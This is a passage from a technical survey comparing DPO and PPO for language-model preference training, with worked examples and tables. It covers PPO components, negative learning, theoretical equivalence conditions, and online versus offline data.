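Standard PPO also performed poorly in these experiments. Its win rate on Pythia was only 56%, compared with 76.7% for DPO, and 50% would mean no improvement over the supervised model. A PPO run that learned more might respond differently to the same changes. The revised version plots the PPO results for weakened negative learning but doesn't give the numbers, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

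### Normalisation, batch size and a moving reference

In 2024, several groups asked which parts of PPO are needed to train a language model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a basic version of PPO that used a batch size of 64, then added three techniques in turn. They trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and CodeLlama 34B on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. For code, the reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

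| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The dialogue column shows scores from a reward model not used in training. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts (pass@5), and the last column shows the same measure for 1,000 attempts.

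On dialogue, basic PPO produced about 94% of the total improvement, and the three techniques together added 0.012. On code, basic PPO made the model much worse at APPS, but adding the techniques made it better than it was before PPO.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 6 of 64 programs pass and the value function predicts zero for every program. Without normalisation or discounting, the passing programs have advantages of 10 and the failing ones zero, so the policy learns nothing directly from its failures. After normalisation, the passing programs have advantages of about 3.1 and the failing ones about −0.3. Normalisation also cancels any error that the value function makes equally on every prompt, but not errors that differ between prompts.

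Large batches make the gradient less noisy, which matters most when successes are rare. If one program in a hundred passes, a batch of 64 contains no success about half the time, while a batch of 512 almost always contains at least one.

The third technique changes the reference model. After each update, the reference becomes a weighted average of its old parameters and the policy's current ones, so it slowly follows the policy. With a weight of 0.99 on the old parameters, it trails a steadily moving policy by roughly 100 updates. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would hold the policy too close to the supervised model on hard tasks. The drawback is that the KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but no longer how far it can go. DPO's derivation starts from a fixed optimum $\pi^*$, which no longer exists because it depends on the changing reference.

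Xu and colleagues credit large batches with the biggest benefit, but their own results don't support this. On introductory APPS problems, normalisation added 20.1 points and large batches added 4.2. On CodeContest, the gains were 7.7 and 4.2 points, and when the model had only ten attempts per problem, large batches reduced the success rate from 6.8% to 5.1%. The order of the additions also matters, because normalisation came first, when there was the most room for improvement, and the experiment doesn't show what effect large batches would have had without it.

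Another safeguard, gradient-norm clipping, limits the total length of a gradient and is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found that batches with extreme gradients were rare but usually had strongly negative endpoint scores. Including those batches changed DPO's scores much more than PPO's, so gradient-norm clipping may matter more for DPO.

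### Removing the critic and the clipping rule

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) removed parts of PPO. They argued that its value function (also called the critic) and its clipping rule guard against very noisy gradients and destructive updates, which are serious problems for a robot that starts out moving at random but less so for a language model that already writes sensible answers. In their experiments, clipping rarely took effect, and simpler policy-gradient methods without a critic matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue.

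One of these methods, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several responses to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. If one of four responses is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong response has −1/3. GRPO's advantages for the same responses differ only in scale.

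The two papers tested different parts of PPO, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether it needs more components or fewer. Xu and colleagues kept the critic and the clipping rule throughout. Their most useful additions, normalisation and large batches, reduce the noise in the gradient, as does comparing several answers to the same prompt. Both papers used models that are now old, and Xu and colleagues' dialogue results suggest that an easy task can hide the need for a component.

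Later methods have mostly dropped the critic, as *Back to Basics* recommends, and the widely used GRPO is one example. Many of these methods still use clipping.

DAPO, a GRPO variant from 2025, keeps clipping but raises the upper limit on the probability ratio, which applies to tokens with positive advantages. It leaves the lower limit unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift toward positive learning that could speed up training but reduce exploration. DAPO's designers introduced it for the opposite purpose, to keep the model's output varied.

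Simple arithmetic supports the designers' view. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 loses its upward push once its probability reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. Raising the limit therefore mainly helps unlikely tokens, which is also a reason to doubt that positive learning always reduces exploration and negative learning always increases it.

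### Training on only successes or only failures

When a program can check answers, researchers can train a model on only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. In one condition, training only raised the probability of correct answers, and in the other it only lowered the probability of wrong ones.

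They measured accuracy with pass@k, the share of problems where at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. At $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$ it also depends on how varied the answers are, since a model that always repeats the same solution gains nothing from more attempts.

Training on failures alone improved on the original model at every $k$ up to 256 and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training on successes alone improved pass@1 but did worse at large $k$. Zhu, Xia and colleagues explain that penalising a wrong answer moves probability to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model, whereas rewarding a right answer concentrates probability on that answer. They propose training on both, with more weight on failures.

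The result is surprising partly because the two kinds of training have the same expected policy gradient. Success-only training gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, while failure-only training gives them 0 and −1. These rewards differ only by a constant, which, like any baseline, doesn't change the expected gradient. The difference between the finished models must therefore come from other sources, such as the limited number of samples, repeated steps on the same batch and the optimiser.

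An example shows how sampling could have this effect. Suppose a model has a separate logit for each answer and gives right answers A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and wrong answer C a probability of 0.4. Each update uses one sample. The table shows how B's log probability changes, in units of the learning rate.

| Sampled answer | Chance | Success-only training | Failure-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
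| A (right) | 50% | −0.18 | 0 |
| B (right) | 10% | +1.22 | 0 |
| C (wrong) | 40% | 0 | +0.08 |
| Average | | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The averages are equal, but success-only training lowers B in five out of six of its updates and depends on an occasional large rise to offset them. If B becomes so rare that the policy stops sampling it, the rise never happens. Failure-only training raises B a little with every update. Once the model has mastered a problem and all the sampled answers are right, failure-only training stops, while success-only training keeps raising whichever right answers it sampled.

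Negative learning doesn't always protect diversity. The wrong answer in the example was common, but when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, the squeezing effect can reduce diversity, as *SPS* reported for GRPO. Failure-only training may therefore help less once a model's remaining mistakes are rare.

Deng and colleagues' experiments also support keeping both signals, since GRPO became slightly less accurate without negative advantages. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes a more selective method, Negative Token Hidden Reward. It looks for tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalise, such as correct steps that also appear in right answers. The method improved average results on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

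These findings may not carry over to training on human preferences. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, so it's clear which responses are failures. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so whether a response counts as a failure depends on the baseline, and an error in PPO's value function can make a success count as a failure or the reverse. The reward model can also be wrong, in which case training only on successes would reinforce flawed responses that it scores too high, and training only on failures would suppress good responses that it scores too low.

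Diversity also has a different value in a chatbot. A high pass@256 is useful when a checker can find the one correct solution among 256 attempts, but a chatbot user usually sees a single answer. Preference training may still need negative learning for other reasons. Wang and colleagues found that periodically halving the weight on negative learning made PPO worse, although they never removed it completely.

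## Do DPO and PPO aim at the same final policy?

In theory, DPO and PPO both lead to $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty, but only under conditions that real training often fails to meet. Most theoretical work compares DPO with "RLHF", meaning a learned reward model followed by perfect optimisation of the policy. The results therefore describe the best policy under each objective, which a real PPO run may not reach.

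### What the equivalence needs

Suppose people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, and the dataset contains many labels for this pair. DPO's average loss on the pair is lowest when $\beta m_{ij} = r_i - r_j$, where $m_{ij}$ is the log-ratio margin. The same relation holds between any two responses under $\pi^*$. For DPO to end at $\pi^*$, four conditions must hold:

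1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labels show each outcome as often as it really occurs.
2. The comparisons link all the relevant responses, at least indirectly. If labellers compare A with B and B with C, the two margins also determine the margin between A and C.
3. The policy can represent $\pi^*$.
4. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

RLHF also needs a reward model that can represent the true reward, and PPO has to find the best policy for it.

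The Bradley–Terry assumption affects whether the final policy is right more than whether the two methods agree. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that DPO and RLHF give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the policy class contains the optimum. The theorem doesn't require human preferences to follow Bradley–Terry. If preferences are circular, both methods fit the same flawed approximation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that the two objectives also have the same optimal solutions when the search is limited to a restricted range of policies.

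### A response that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues constructed an example with three responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. If the policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. C's probability doesn't appear in the formula, so the last two policies in this table have the same DPO loss.

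| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another policy with zero DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

PPO's objective rules out the last policy because $\pi^*$ only rescales the reference probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. Coverage is the condition that fails, because no comparison links C to A or B.

The exact zero overstates PPO's protection in practice, because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. The reward model wasn't trained on any comparison with C either, so its score for C is an extrapolation. If that score is 1 higher than A's, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ makes C about 44 times as likely as A.

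The example also doesn't show that DPO training would reach the bad policy, since C's probability can rise relative to A's only if the responses share parameters. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the preference data. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

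They also prove that every PPO solution minimises the DPO loss, but some DPO solutions don't maximise PPO's objective. So if a PPO solution exploits a flawed reward model, it is also a possible solution for DPO. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution.

### One label per pair

Many preference datasets contain only one label for each pair, so the chosen response appears to win every time and DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in this case, the policies that minimise the loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

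Models trained with DPO still resemble their reference models in practice, partly because developers stop training early. The final policy then depends on when they stop and on settings such as the learning rate. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity make DPO's connection to RLHF ambiguous, so this connection can't fully explain why DPO works well.

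The reward model's loss has the same flaw, because the score difference on a pair with one label can also grow without limit. But developers stop training the reward model too, so its scores stay finite. With those scores, the KL-penalized objective has an optimal policy that does depend on $\beta$ and the reference model.

Hu and colleagues also prove that DPO can't improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. This doesn't distinguish DPO from PPO. In their experiments, an ideal policy is one whose probabilities match human preferences. For example, it might give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when people prefer the first to the second two times out of three. If the reference model already has these probabilities, the objective that DPO and PPO share has its optimum at about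 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 when $\beta = 1$, so a perfect PPO run would also move away from the ideal policy.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum favours the chosen response in every pair. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows why it might not:

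$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the reward difference can't make up for it.

Suppose there are only two responses, and the reference model gives the chosen one a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.90. The reward difference is 1 and $\beta$ is 1, so people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time. The RLHF optimum gives the chosen response a probability of only about 0.23. The table shows the DPO loss for several policies.

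| Probability of the chosen response | Log-ratio margin | Loss if it wins every label | Average loss if it wins 73% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 1.19 |

When the chosen response is preferred in every comparison, the loss falls by more than half between the first two rows, but the policy in the second row still produces the rejected response 77% of the time. A lower DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that a model is more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one.

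But the example doesn't support the claim about equivalence. When the labels follow the true 73% preference, DPO's loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 0.23, which is also the RLHF optimum. The two methods agree even though both give the rejected response the higher probability. When the chosen response wins every label, DPO pushes its probability toward 1. This also happens if the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.90, for which the RLHF optimum is about 0.96. The labels therefore cause the difference between the methods, regardless of which response is more likely under the reference model.

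Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they change their assumption about labels within the proof. They use Bradley–Terry probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, but assume that the chosen response always wins to show that the methods disagree when the condition fails. In an appendix, they acknowledge that DPO's algebra works whichever response the optimum favours.

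They report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. This figure is probably weak evidence about the quality of the reference model. The log probability of a whole response depends heavily on its length, and the difference in log probability between the two responses in a pair had a standard deviation of about 47. The reward term averaged only 0.2, so it could rarely change which response the optimum favoured. That average implies a typical reward difference of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, people would then prefer the chosen response just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale from the one Bradley–Terry assumes.

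Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for favouring chosen responses, so its target policy differs from RLHF's by design. CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The bonus may well be useful, but this result doesn't show whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

### When the policy can't represent the optimum

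A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every distribution over them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then chooses the policy whose log ratios imply preference probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by the number of times it appears in the data. If the model can represent a policy that matches the true reward exactly, the weights don't affect which policy DPO chooses. Otherwise, DPO fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones.

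Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It therefore can't make A more likely relative to C without making B less likely relative to C. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it gives all three responses equal probability. The next table shows the results at $\beta = 1$, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

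| Policy | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all comparisons | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

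When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But it can fit this preference only by making B, the best response, much less likely, so the average reward falls below the reference model's. This happens despite full coverage, since the reference model produces all three responses and the data include comparisons between every pair.

RLHF avoids this because it learns the reward separately and then finds the best policy the single parameter allows. With limited data, though, a reward model trained almost entirely on comparisons of A with C would have little information about B, so RLHF could also produce a poor policy.

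Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the log ratio of each response in the training data. These numbers are meant to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty limits how much of the rest they absorb. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

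The theory may not explain this large gain. The penalty is zero only when the gradients of the responses' log probabilities, each multiplied by its extra number, add up to zero. If a model has many more parameters than training responses, these gradients are usually linearly independent, so the sum is zero only when every extra number is zero. Enforcing the constraint strictly would then turn AuxDPO back into DPO, so the gain must depend on enforcing it loosely.

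### Which method has the advantage?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and PPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It scores each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
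| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If only the policy is limited, collecting new pairs from the current policy doesn't always help DPO match RLHF. If the policy and reward model are both limited but can express the same reward functions, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

One argument for DPO is that PPO inherits the errors of its reward model. In the top right cell, the reward model can't represent human preferences, so it loses information that PPO can't recover. This concern is realistic because reward models are often smaller than policies. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

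But this reply makes a demanding assumption, that the policy can represent the optimum. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while the policy has to choose each token according to how well the response is likely to turn out, which depends on both the reward and the reference model. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is therefore more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. DPO can also learn a bad reward through its log ratios, and those errors directly affect the policy.

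The policy's harder task can also require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with two-token responses, where only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69 and $d$ is 1,000, though the formulas leave out constants.

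This advantage requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features, and such an estimator is hard to compute. For a more practical estimator, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$. At those sample sizes, the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than that bound, so the proof doesn't show that this estimator beats DPO.

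Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large on a safety dataset. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward model. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model learned preferences better than DPO's log ratios when data were scarce. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model, so model size doesn't explain the result.

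## Does the difference come from the loss or from the data?

Most comparisons of DPO and PPO change the loss and the training data together. Experiments that change one at a time suggest that most of the difference comes from the data.

### Head-to-head results from 2024

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of PPO and also compared PPO with DPO on the same models and tasks. The dialogue data came from HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. They also tried iterative DPO, which for dialogue meant sampling new pairs of responses from the latest model in each round and labelling them with a reward model.

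| Method | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The APPS columns show pass@5. For CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and public tests helped select ten to submit. On dialogue, GPT-4 compared responses from PPO and DPO and preferred PPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

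The code results are weaker evidence about DPO's loss than they seem. On CodeContest, the DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one epoch it produced meaningless fragments. On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the base model. When none passed the tests, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The supervised model solves only 3.9% of competition problems in five attempts. If the training problems were about as hard as the test problems, nearly all the competition-level pairs combined a dataset solution with one of the model's own failed programs.

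Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the labelled data more tightly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on each of five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and sampled responses to the same prompts. The scores below are averages over six categories covering 11 benchmarks.

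| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, changing DPO's score by 6.3 points. PPO's largest average gain over DPO was 2.9 points in coding, but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Some of these averages depend heavily on a single dataset. On Nectar, PPO scored 6.6 points higher than DPO in coding and 8.0 lower in truthfulness, and on Chatbot Arena its whole lead came from the safety score.

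Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's UltraFeedback average slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of higher scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, although a sentence in the paper's text reports that DPO scored higher.

### Why DPO sometimes wins

In the first version of the paper on negative learning, DPO's win rate on Pythia was more than 20 points higher than PPO's. The choice of preference data probably doesn't explain this gap, because Wang and colleagues trained DPO on UltraFeedback, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO on that dataset.

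Tuning is a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues' basic PPO solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. DPO would have won on that test if they had not added the three techniques to PPO. Tuning matters less on dialogue, where even basic PPO scored 0.706 and beat both forms of DPO.

The reward model also limits what PPO can learn. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on UltraFeedback prompts with four different reward models and got win rates between 25.7% and 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a judge-scored benchmark. That six-point range is substantial but would not by itself account for a gap of 20 points.

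The apparent size of a difference also depends on the kind of evaluation. An average over benchmarks includes knowledge tests, whose scores preference training hardly changed in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, so a large change in style may move the average by only a point. Their PPO models also beat their DPO models by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses, so using a judge model doesn't necessarily favour DPO.

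The effect of training length can depend on the benchmark. When Ivison and colleagues trained PPO for longer, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while scores on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell. A short PPO run could look weak by win rate and strong by other measures. The two papers differ in all these respects, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

### Fresh samples and negative learning

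Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested the effects of fresh sampling and negative learning separately. They designed three tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length:

- In Min Length, shorter responses were better, so the best responses were ones the starting model rarely wrote.
- In Mode Length, the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the dataset, so the starting model already wrote many good responses.
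- Skew Length used the same reward as Min Length, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to much shorter lengths, so the data no longer resembled the model's output.

To vary freshness, they trained PPO in minibatches of 64 responses and changed how many responses it sampled at a time, from 64 to 256. At 64, every update used text from the current policy, while at 256, the last of the four updates on each batch used text from a policy three updates old. Fresher samples gave better results in Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference in Mode Length. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, fresher samples also helped the policy-gradient method REINFORCE and a weighted form of supervised learning.

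The location of the best responses matters because an offline dataset rarely contains responses that are unlikely under the starting model. If a response has probability 0.001 under that model, only about 0.2% of stored pairs will contain it. Once training has raised its probability to 0.05, nearly 10% of fresh pairs will contain it, but the share in the offline dataset will still be about 0.2%.

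To isolate the effect of negative learning, Tajwar and colleagues compared offline DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. DPO did much better in Min Length and Skew Length and about the same in Mode Length. It also made larger gains on AlpacaFarm and, with Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback. The loss matters in this comparison, but negative learning can't explain why PPO would beat DPO, since both use it.

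Combining the two worked best in Min Length and Skew Length, where DPO on fresh pairs labelled by a reward model converged faster than offline DPO and PPO, and to a better result. In Mode Length, all the methods performed similarly. The results come from small models and an artificial reward, and Tajwar and colleagues caution that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO underperforms because of its loss.

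### The same loss, online and offline

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* keeps the loss fixed and changes only the source of the responses. Its experiments use IPO, which trains the log-ratio margin toward a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

An 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of human judges to relabel four datasets, on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, were trained directly on these labels. For the online runs, a second preference model, the same size as the policies, was trained on the same labels and then evaluated the policy's new responses during training. The 11-billion-parameter model scored the results on 2,048 prompts, and neither method had access to it during training.

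At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons than offline training, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was wider on summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so tuning should have favoured offline training.

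They then changed the offline data to look for the cause.

| Data for offline training | Result |
|---|---|
| All pairs from an online run, in their original order | Reproduces the online run |
| The same pairs, shuffled | Little better than the original offline data, except on general chat |
| Pairs from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the supervised model |
| A response from the supervised model against one from the policy after 800 steps | Better than pairs from two later policies, and roughly level with the original data |

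Most surprisingly, training on the pairs in the third row hardly helped. Their responses were much better than those in the original data, but the starting model was unlikely to write them. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

### Moving from offline to online DPO

Sampling can be more or less fresh, depending on how many updates pass between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this number in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the final answer, and on general chat, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the response. Their offline pairs came from the starting model, so the comparison covers the age of the responses but not the effects of text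 from other models.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
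| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The mathematics columns show accuracy on two sets of problems. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length and were judged by an older GPT-4 model, while GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. In each of the four columns, offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement over the starting model.

Refreshing the responses at every step wasn't necessary. On mathematics, a refresh every 100 updates worked as well as fully online training. On chat, the same interval was unstable, perhaps because the training set had only 1,000 prompts. DPO went through all of them in 32 updates, so it would have trained on the same increasingly outdated responses about three times before the next refresh.

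DPO still had problems when run online. Lanchantin and colleagues saw training diverge suddenly and had to adjust the optimiser. On mathematics, the model's responses became much shorter unless the researchers also updated the reference model.

The experiment used GRPO, which has no value function, and made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. It therefore compares online DPO with policy-gradient learning in general, and can't show whether PPO's value function or clipping would help.

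### Does coverage explain the gap?

According to the coverage explanation, online training works better because it covers more of the responses the model can produce. This fits Tajwar and colleagues' results, where fresh samples helped when good responses were rare under the starting model and made little difference when they were common.

The results with shuffled data are evidence against the simplest form of the explanation. The shuffled data contained every response from the online run, with the same labels, yet offline training still performed much worse than online training on most datasets. Mild shuffling did no harm, which suggests that a pair is useful while the policy being trained is still close to the one that generated it. A wide dataset doesn't guarantee this closeness, because at any point in training most of its pairs may come from a much earlier or later policy.

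Coverage explains the results better when the loss doesn't lower the likelihood of any responses directly. The same researchers repeated the experiment with a loss that only raises the likelihood of the better response in each pair, and shuffled online data then worked about as well as online training. So the timing of the data seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the likelihood of worse responses. However, this loss moved the policy over a limited range of KL divergence, where stale data may do less harm.

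### Fresh negatives

Fresh rejected responses are mistakes that the policy still makes. Suppose an update cuts a response's probability to a tenth. If the probability was 0.2, the update frees 0.18 for other responses. If it was 0.001, the same change in log probability frees only 0.0009, which is 200 times less. As a stored dataset ages, more of DPO's negative learning goes into lowering the probability of responses that are already unlikely, which also risks squeezing.

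The likelihood measurements mostly agree with this account. In the IPO experiments, the probability of chosen responses fell in every setting, and it fell most in offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues found no substantial fall in online and semi-online DPO on mathematics, and adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses didn't help. But stale data don't always cause a fall. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Mistral 7B offline on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely, probably because the two responses in a pair often came from models of different ability and had little in common.

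Fresh negatives also don't help if nothing distinguishes the policy's bad samples from its good ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* analyses a version of SPIN, a method that always treats a human demonstration as the chosen response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, the expected push from the rejected samples is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so the expected update is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

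### Is it easier to learn a verifier?

Labels for fresh samples usually come from a reward model trained on the same human comparisons that DPO could have used directly. The reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than those comparisons do, and sampling from the policy adds none, so it is puzzling that fresh samples would help.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, a few simple rules are enough to check a filled-in sudoku, but solving one takes much more work. For tasks like this, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, even if it has the same architecture as the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies that fit the comparisons, including many that are optimal only for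 complicated rules.

The paper's experiments train Pythia models on summarisation and use DPO for both online and offline training, so the optimiser can't cause the difference. The researchers report evidence that several other explanations, including better regularisation and a computational benefit from on-policy sampling, don't fully account for it.

Some of the IPO results support the idea. The preference model reached 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data, while an offline policy of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference model was also more accurate than either policy on the online policy's new responses. Besides its simpler task, it had the advantage of processing both responses together, whereas a policy has to score each one separately.

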